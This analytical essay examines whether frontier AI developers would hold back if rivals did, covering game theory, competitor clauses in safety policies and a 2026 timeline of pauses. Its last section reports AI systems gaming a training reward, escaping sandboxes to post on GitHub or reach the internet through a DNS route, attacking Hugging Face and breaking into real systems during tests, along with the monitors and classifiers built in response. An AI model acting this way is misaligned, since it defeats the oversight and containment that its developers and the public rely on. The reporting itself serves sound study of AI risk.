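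Companies may not feel far enough ahead to hold back, even when they are. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. Judging by policy, the implicit answer was that a larger lead is always better. If executives think this way, no lead would be large enough for them to hold back.

A company's nearest competitor is usually American. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of Amodei's second essay, contrasts Anthropic's caution with Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases are weak evidence that Google won't slow down, because they show when it finished those models, not how fast it is training the next one. OpenAI, meanwhile, had paused training of its newest model for just over two weeks before September, and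 its largest planned run was reportedly still on hold when Altman replied to Amodei. So a close rival can slow down, but OpenAI did so after trouble with its own agents rather than to follow a competitor.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a June post on the Tech Trenches blog, pointed out a further weakness in a pledge that depends on every rival. If one company will never agree, the others never have to keep their word, so any developer that would rather not slow down has a permanent excuse. Anthropic could avoid this by naming the rivals that matter, or by stating how large a lead it needs.

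### From coordination to compulsion

By the end of November, the executives were asking for legislation. Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block training runs as well as releases. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. He argued that only a legal mandate would make every company comply.

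The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that week that there was no path forward without regulation.

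These requests for a legal mandate suggest little trust, since an executive who expected his rivals to reciprocate would have less need of one. A law can work without trust, even in a prisoner's dilemma, because penalties make it less profitable to continue while rivals hold back. The requests also fit an assurance game in which one or two companies refuse to hold back.

Employees were more alarmed. According to Ya Libnan, Axios had reported shortly before Thanksgiving that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed parts of the report. These employees were talking about their own companies, but their views could also inform a rival's expectations, because a company is more likely to stop training new models if its researchers want to stop. Jacob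 Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September over his concern that AI companies were putting competition before safety.

Public comments overrepresent people who feel strongly enough to speak. An anonymous survey of staff at each company could measure how likely they think each rival is to stop if the others do, which is the trust the models depend on. Anthropic already polls its researchers on other matters, and in March it asked 130 of them how much more they produced with AI.

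### What the speakers gain, and what they give up

Anthropic had commercial reasons to want an orderly race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that the company was winning, had been profitable for two straight quarters and was preparing to sell shares. A shared limit on the pace of AI development would make it harder for rivals to overtake it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company completed the largest share offering on record on 19 November, raising $81 billion.

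Regulation can also burden smaller rivals. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture because large companies can absorb fixed compliance costs that makers of small specialised models can't. Gomez objects on similar grounds, though his company, Cohere, is one of those that would lose. In September Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government.

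Musk gave up nothing by making his endorsement, and he had a business interest in Anthropic, the company he was praising. It was a major customer of his data centres, according to International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Altman announced that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, but this may not have changed the company's timetable. A month earlier, its finance chief had told staff that a listing could come as early as 2027.

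Anthropic's claim involves the largest sacrifice. In the second essay, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic had also begun waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), adds that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety.

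If rivals are only a few months apart, a six-week delay is a real commercial sacrifice. It sets back dangerous capabilities by much less, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland's model gives a median setback of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later.

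The delay also falls short as a costly signal because outsiders can't confirm it. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk, so it probably did postpone something. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors.

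Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. But nobody can tell how much of the rise was a response to the delay, because an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. If investors do reward restraint, the delay costs Anthropic less, and rivals can infer less from it about Anthropic's intentions. Rivals would also have a selfish reason to copy the delay.

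### Which game the statements describe

Very few of the statements address what each company would do once its rivals had verifiably stopped. One would need to know that to tell a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game.

Favaro and Clark expect that Anthropic would stop if its rivals did, which would put it in an assurance game. They also describe an enormous incentive to defect quietly, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Both claims can be true if the payoff from defecting depends on whether rivals can see it. A company that openly carries on gains little because its rivals soon resume, while one that hides its work might keep the lead. But a company that meant to cheat would also promise to stop, since it gains most when others hold back.

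In November, however, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason would disappear if a pause bound everyone. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and presumes that he wouldn't. If that is correct, neither game describes his view of such a pause, because both assume that each side prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. Either could still describe his view of a slower pace or a short pause.

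Companies' conduct is somewhat more informative than their statements. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a company gives up nothing unless someone compels it. Anthropic delayed a training run without asking its rivals to do the same. Either it isn't in a prisoner's dilemma for sacrifices of that size, or it had its own reasons for the delay, such as protecting valuable model weights from theft. For larger sacrifices, Anthropic and its competitors ask for agreements or laws. The evidence modestly favours an assurance game for small, visible steps, but doesn't establish which game applies to a long pause.

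Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January, and it has not made this conditional on what rivals do. If a competitor has pulled ahead by then and the safety work is still unfinished, Anthropic's decision will be better evidence of whether it holds back than either essay.

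## What written safety policies say about rivals

Anthropic can consult its written safety policy when it decides in January whether to extend its delay. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. Such a policy lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a developer intends to have in place once its AI models reach them. The policies are voluntary, and companies can change them. Several include clauses about competitors, which are a better guide than any interview to how the company would respond to a rival.

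### How Anthropic gave up its pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched capability levels with the safeguards each would require. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. A rewrite in October 2024 gave the company more flexibility in testing but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

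Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that under earlier versions the company promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, but society faces the combined risk from all developers. The policy argues that a company that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research and would leave the least careful developers to set the pace, a worry that Favaro and Clark repeated in June. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

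In a remark to TIME that Semafor quoted, an executive said more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

Under the new policy, Anthropic plans to take some measures whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

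People disagree about how much of a change this was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had also warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The post admits that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and it blames Anthropic for that impression. Rivals had some reason to take the old pledge at face value, since a promise to delay "if needed" doesn't normally include an exception for when competitors carry on.

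Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. The company therefore gave up the pledge when it might soon have had to act on it. This timing fits its stated reason, since a promise to pause unilaterally doesn't hold a company back until a threshold is close. It also fits the less flattering explanation that Anthropic no longer wanted to keep the promise once it might slow the company down.

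In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. A company can do that without a policy, and rivals can't plan around a pause that is left to Anthropic's discretion.

### What the clauses require

An appendix to Anthropic's policy contains three commitments about competitors. Two require delay, but only for "highly capable" models, those that cross the policy's threshold for automated research. The third requires Anthropic to try to copy a competitor's better safeguard.

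OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers the dangerous capabilities that OpenAI tracks, allows the company to lower its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied it on 1 September.

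In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety, and came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's adoption of the protocols could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month compared a model's dangers with what people could already do without it. Its most serious category covered models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a Meta model could fall outside it if a rival had already released a comparable one.

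| Document | Trigger | Who judges, and on what evidence | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026: in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and no competitor soon will | Anthropic, on "clear evidence" | It delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, July 2026: careful competitors | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | Anthropic, on "strong evidence" | It delays until it matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction |
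| Anthropic, July 2026: a better safeguard | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Anthropic, on "strong evidence" | It makes a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI, after rigorous confirmation | It may lower its own requirements, within limits |
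| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | A careful project is close to artificial general intelligence, for example with a better-than-even chance within two years | OpenAI, case by case | It stops competing and assists |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind, with no fixed test | It may not adopt some of its own |
| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools already make the same harm possible | Meta, by comparing its model with what is available | The model can fall into a less restricted category |

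Each company judges its rivals for itself, but the policies differ in what happens when a company lacks information. OpenAI's requirements stay in place if it can't establish what safeguards a rival has, whereas neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies if it can't establish how far ahead it is or how careful its competitors are. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment.

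Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, when it is well ahead and when it has close competitors who are all careful. Its executives most often describe a third situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is not careful. For that situation, Anthropic says in its policy only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

The commitment that applies when Anthropic is ahead also ends once its lead is no longer significant. Suppose Anthropic leads by five months and stops treating its lead as significant at two. If it pauses while its nearest rival continues at the usual speed, it is free to resume after three months, however much safety work remains. Anthropic doesn't define a significant lead, so neither its rivals nor its own staff can calculate how long the commitment would require it to pause.

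Anthropic's commitment about careful competitors no longer applies if even one rival close to having highly capable models is careless. If four rivals are that close and each independently has an 80% chance of making a strong safety argument, the chance that all four do is 41%. With two rivals, it is 64%. The Tech Trenches blog's objection to pledges that depend on every rival therefore applies here too.

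Anthropic's commitment for when it leads fits what the first section calls rivalry, because the restraint ends once a competitor catches up. The commitment about careful competitors fits cooperation. OpenAI's Charter fits neither very well, because in it OpenAI promised to stop competing with a developer that was winning the race.

### A threshold already met

These clauses began to matter in practice in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research.

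There are two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, which Anthropic relied on, is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. A doubling means two years of progress in one. If better hardware and methods normally make training nine times as effective each year, the doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective in a year.

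Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The policy covers highly capable models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the first half of the trigger may now be met. But Anthropic hasn't identified those models or given a date, and it says it is still evaluating the implications.

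The decision was close, and experts disagreed about when the threshold had been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to unpublished data, agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

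Rivals have much less information. Anthropic keeps some of its forecasts private, and it said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Competition thus leads the company to withhold some of the evidence rivals would need to predict whether it will hold back.

Even if the threshold is met, a binding delay requires evidence about competitors. One commitment requires Anthropic to show that nobody else will soon have such a model, which would be hard if, as Amodei believes, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other requires strong evidence that every competitor near the threshold is careful. Anthropic could therefore announce that it has crossed its most important threshold and still have no duty to delay.

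The old policy would probably have been stricter. In March 2025, Anthropic created a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration, with its own required safeguards. Reaching that threshold without the safeguards would have required Anthropic to pause, regardless of competitors. The comparison is rough because the definitions have since changed.

If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies continuing partly by the risk that other companies create anyway, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs in its risk report. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide. A published report with such a comparison would show competitors that their own conduct had affected Anthropic's decision.

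### What rivals can learn from version 3.0

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Calvin included version 3.0 in a list of the company's worrying decisions because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei answered with his own list, which included the delayed release of an earlier Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi thinks these choices involved real sacrifices, but that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to make them.

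Calvin's criticism matters for rivals' expectations because the old pledge helped them predict what Anthropic would do in a close race. If the most safety-minded developer won't promise to stop alone, the others have less reason to think anyone will. They may also find it easier to defend a similar exception of their own.

Defenders of the rewrite can reply that rivals learn nothing from a promise they don't expect the company to keep. If rivals already assumed that Anthropic would rewrite the pledge rather than obey it, the rewrite only made public what they believed. The new clauses might be more informative, since they describe a response a company could plausibly want to carry out.

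Whether a doubtful pledge was worth keeping depends on how much trust a rival needs. Suppose the pledge had made a rival 20% confident that Anthropic would stop, and version 3.0 reduced this to 8%. In the assurance game of the first section, holding back requires a probability above two thirds, so the rival would race both before and after the change. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example with a moderately slow flow of news, a firm needs about 17% confidence to stop first and 9% to stop at an agreed moment. A rival in that example would be willing to stop first before the change, but unwilling to stop even at an agreed moment after it. A pledge that most people disbelieve can therefore still affect behavior, but only where restraint already looks attractive.

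A company that makes a conditional promise to match careful competitors rewards them for being careful, whereas one that stops regardless of what its rivals do gives them no extra reason to stop. Anthropic makes this argument, and hopes its commitments will help avoid an inadvertent race to the bottom if other developers invest in showing that they take safety seriously.

But the reward is weak as written, because if only OpenAI made a convincing safety case, Anthropic would have no obligation in return as long as another company near the threshold had not made one. Promising to match each careful competitor separately would give OpenAI a better reason to go first, though Anthropic would then risk falling behind the company that wasn't careful.

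OpenAI's conduct since February counts against the stronger claim that version 3.0 made it impossible for others to hold back. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, and said it did so without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. But the pause followed trouble with OpenAI's own AI agents, so it can't show how the company would have acted without an incident, when expectations about rivals should matter most.

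OpenAI had faced similar criticism earlier, when critics of its updated Preparedness Framework singled out the clause about rivals (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, judged that the framework wasn't much of a commitment anyway and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to capabilities at the top level, Critical. Astra reached that level for cybersecurity in September 2026.

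### The race to the top

Anthropic has long claimed that its example improves other companies' practices. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and stresses that it doesn't mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Competitors can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and they may copy responsible practices that attract good staff. The public can oversee the industry better once companies publish detailed risk analyses.

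Safety policies are a good test because their release dates are public. Anthropic released its policy on 19 September 2023, OpenAI (2023) released the first version of its own on 18 December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Both later policies had the same basic plan as Anthropic's, which was to name dangerous capabilities and decide in advance how to respond.

The order of events fits Amodei's claim, but a common source could also explain it. In a document from May 2026, OpenAI traced part of its approach to METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies. Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a policy, which may have made the idea look practical. But OpenAI might have acted on METR's proposal without that example, and the order alone can't show whether it would have.

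Companies gained another reason to publish safety policies in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul, 16 of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Meta published its framework and xAI a draft in the weeks before the deadline. The Seoul commitments explain that timing better than Anthropic's policy, published 17 months earlier, though the governments and companies at Seoul had existing policies to draw on.

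The main wording of the Seoul promise not to develop an unacceptably dangerous model made no exception for cases where rivals were careless. Within a year, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each added one to their own frameworks, and in 2026 Anthropic reorganised its whole policy around the problem. The companies therefore share a general plan, but each still decides for itself whether to stop when rivals do not.

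Companies wrote another set of documents in response to legislation. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices met California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It kept the Preparedness Framework for measures that go beyond the law. Anthropic also wrote a separate framework for California, which Calvin describes as weaker than the company's main policy, with no binding provisions on using models inside the company. thezvi takes the two Anthropic documents as evidence that companies will write one version for the law and another as their real policy. Such documents show that a law can make companies publish something, but they are weak evidence of a race to the top.

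Exceptions may spread in the same way as safeguards, because a company that wants to loosen a promise can point to competitors that have done so, just as a safety team can point to stricter ones. OpenAI published its clause about careless rivals in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0. Anthropic didn't simply copy OpenAI, since it already had its own warning about revising commitments. If OpenAI's rewritten framework makes delay depend on its lead, as Anthropic's does, that would be reasonable evidence that one company's looser terms had influenced the other's.

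Amodei acknowledges that staying in the lead, where Anthropic's example has the most influence, also accelerates the field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore draws competitors into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards safety standards that he considers inadequate. He also doubts the evidence from recruiting, since candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they care about a practice to please the company. The companies they turn down then get a false impression of how much the practice matters. Rivals might therefore adopt even a good practice for a reason that could disappear once they looked more closely.

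Anthropic promises to copy a competitor's better safeguard if it is no harder for Anthropic to introduce than it was for the competitor. The race to the top is most likely to work in cases like this, where the developer needn't slow down. Publishing a policy or improving a filter can meet both conditions, but spending six months on safety while a rival trains its next model would mean slowing down.

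### Whether companies keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) offers some evidence on how well companies have kept less demanding promises. It used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, based on what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

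These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as a company with no security. This matters less to a rival trying to form expectations, because the rival can't see undisclosed security either. But none of the eight commitments required a company to stop while its competitors continued, so we can't infer much from a high score about what would happen if a company did stop.

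Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several lapses. It completed one set of evaluations three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and one set was not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

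The extension shows why compliance is a poor guide to restraint. A company that admits to being three days late seems to take its rules seriously, but it can still avoid breaking a rule by changing it before having to obey it, as happened with Version 3.0. An auditor comparing the company's conduct with the current text would then find nothing wrong.

The current policy calls for an outside review about once a year that covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, and the company must publish them by the day they take effect. A rival that relied on a clause could therefore learn of its removal only on the day it was removed. Three months' notice would make such a commitment more useful to competitors while still letting Anthropic change it later.

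### How a slide begins

Suppose firms A and B each have a policy that lets them relax their safeguards if a rival's are weaker, and both start with safeguards at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. If each sees the other's safeguards correctly, neither policy lets its firm relax them, so both stay at 8.

Competing firms can start weakening their safeguards without either breaking a promise. Suppose A's safeguards rate an 8, but B can't see some of them and thinks they rate a 6. Under a clause that allows a firm to match its rival, B lowers its own to 6. A correctly sees that B is at 6 and lowers its own to match. B may later discover its mistake, but A will already have dropped to 6.

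OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the rival helps. If that means staying one point higher, B goes down only to 7, and A remains at 8 because it has to stay one point above B.

But the requirement fails if both firms consistently underestimate each other by two points. B mistakes A's 8 for a 6 and moves to 7. A mistakes that 7 for a 5 and moves to 6. B then moves to 5, A to 4, and so on until both reach 1. At every step, the firm that relaxes believes it is the more careful of the two. Both firms' levels fall whenever the error is larger than the margin, because each firm moves to its rival's true level, minus the error, plus the margin.

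A third company, C, can also start the decline. If C releases a system with safeguards at 3, A and B may both lower theirs, even if they see everything correctly. The table shows where they end up under different policy wordings.

| What the clause allows | B misreads A once | Both always underestimate by 2 | C releases at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the rival | A 6, B 6 | A 0, B 0 | A 3, B 3 |
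| Staying one point above the rival | A 8, B 7 | A 1, B 1 | A 4, B 4 |
| The same, but never below 5 | A 8, B 7 | A 5, B 5 | A 5, B 5 |
| One point above, after an accurate outside check | A 8, B 8 | A 8, B 8 | A 4, B 4 |
| One point above, with both the check and the floor | A 8, B 8 | A 8, B 8 | A 5, B 5 |

An outside check prevents a series of reductions in safeguards that starts with a mistake, while a floor on safeguards limits the damage from a competitor that really is careless. OpenAI's policy includes a margin and requires rigorous confirmation, but OpenAI does the confirming itself. Its limit on overall risk may not work as a floor, because each reduction can add only a little to the risk that others have already created. Anthropic's promise to maintain its present safeguards against chemical and biological weapons is closer to a floor, but Anthropic makes no equivalent promise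 about delay.

A clause should also require a firm to restore its safeguards once the reason for relaxing them no longer applies, which would return B to 8 in the second row. The firm should also have to announce the change before making it. OpenAI already promises to acknowledge such a change publicly, but doesn't specify how far in advance. If B had to give 30 days' notice and name the weakness it thought it had found in A's safeguards, A could correct B if it was wrong, before either firm relaxed its safeguards.

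## What happened when developers slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their work several times in 2026. OpenAI attributed one of these pauses, an August slowdown of its Astra model, to its written safety policy. Most of the others followed problems with the companies' own models. The companies' posts include enough dates to reconstruct much of what happened and to check whether a rival could have known about a pause in time to respond.

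### Early stops at both companies

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model started to cheat. It wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and added many caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a version from before the model learned these habits, changed the training tasks and resumed training, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

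A longer stop came in April, when Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for reinforcement learning (RL) for about a month. In RL, a model attempts tasks in simulated environments and gets rewards for good results. Anthropic had been building environments faster than it could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. Training itself may have continued, since the post describes a freeze on changes.

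That spring, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Gizmodo reported that, around the same time, Anthropic said it would not release Mythos publicly because of cybersecurity concerns. It gave selected organisations access instead, and in June it extended access to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

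Anthropic suspended its latest models later in June, but Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes the suspension as the result of government action. Rivals can learn something about the US government from it, but very little about what Anthropic would do by choice.

OpenAI's first pause of the year involved a model designed to work alone for very long periods. A few staff were using it under monitoring when it began to work around restrictions. In one case, it was instructed to post results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and a monitor that follows a whole session, and then restored limited access. It disclosed this on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026),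 after the model had been back in use for several weeks.

OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post that leaked the technique, but other participants in the public contest had already seen and used it. One of their entries came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing. Opus credited OpenAI's model.

### The Hugging Face attack

On the day OpenAI published that post, it discovered that a swarm of its agents was attacking Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the attack the next day.

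OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more restricted way to run them fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI explained the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Kahn dates the start of the pause to late July, so the two weeks were already over when OpenAI announced it.

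OpenAI slowed Astra for a separate reason. The model had played no part in the attack, but on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its policy. It paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and delayed the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported this the same day and added that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House. Earlier that week, an OpenAI engineer had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

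OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August and said so on 1 September, when it also confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later it announced Astra's launch and limited access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions. The run was for future versions of Astra, so the pause delayed them more than it delayed the launch.

OpenAI's tests suggest it used the time well. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the previous model. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, the previous model targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and it doesn't say how much of the improvement came from the delay rather than from work it had already planned.

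The new safeguards also use computing power for as long as they run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the AI work it monitors. If the computing budget for that work is fixed, about 17 of every 100 units now go to monitoring, which leaves about 83 for the work. Over a year, the monitored work loses about as much computing power as it would in a two-month stop, roughly four times the length of the pause.

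Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all of them that day when it found signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. The review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All three involved test environments from an outside contractor, Irregular, in which someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic published these findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

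After the incidents, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect escape attempts. It disclosed this only in the post of 31 August. By then it had restarted its internal and external cyber tests and most RL training, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or a newer classifier.

### OpenAI's second training pause

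On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post without internet access. It found that the service for translating web addresses into numerical ones could still reach the internet, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. It first asked for the capital of France to test the route, and after getting the answer, it sent 18 more questions, most of them containing clues from its task.

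OpenAI stopped that training run and decided not to train the model any further. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported. It would restart only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further.

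The incident came 33 days after OpenAI announced its new security measures. Under those measures, staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm on the most serious alerts, and if they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. In September, the run failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Kahn concludes that the August improvements were insufficient. However, OpenAI's monitoring caught the agent, and the company made the incident public within five days.

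OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, had said they found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

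The latest case is Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model. The company's October share prospectus mentioned a delay, probably the same one. If so, this is the only stop of the year that rivals could have heard about before it began.

### How long the news took

The table gives the detection lags that the dates allow.

| What stopped | Began | Became public | Ended | Status when the news came |
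|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff use of the long-running model | Not disclosed | 20 July | Several weeks earlier | Over |
| Anthropic: changes to RL environments | April | By 31 August | After about a month | Over |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests | 23 July | 30 July, after 7 days | By 31 August | No restart announced |
| OpenAI: RL on models for deployment | Late July | 18 August, after 18–28 days | After two weeks | Over |
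| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | After the incidents came to light | 31 August, after at most 39 days | Mostly by 31 August | Mostly over |
| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | Not disclosed | 18 August | 28 August | In force |
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | 7 August | 7 August | In stages | In force |
| OpenAI: all training of its most capable models | 20 September | 25 September, after 5 days | 1 October | In force |
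| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November | 26 October, in outline | January at the earliest | Not yet begun |

Anthropic halted its cyber tests on 23 July. The halt became public a week later, and a fuller account followed on 31 August, 39 days after the halt. Anthropic's RL pause became public at most 39 days after it began, since the company had no known reason for that pause before 23 July.

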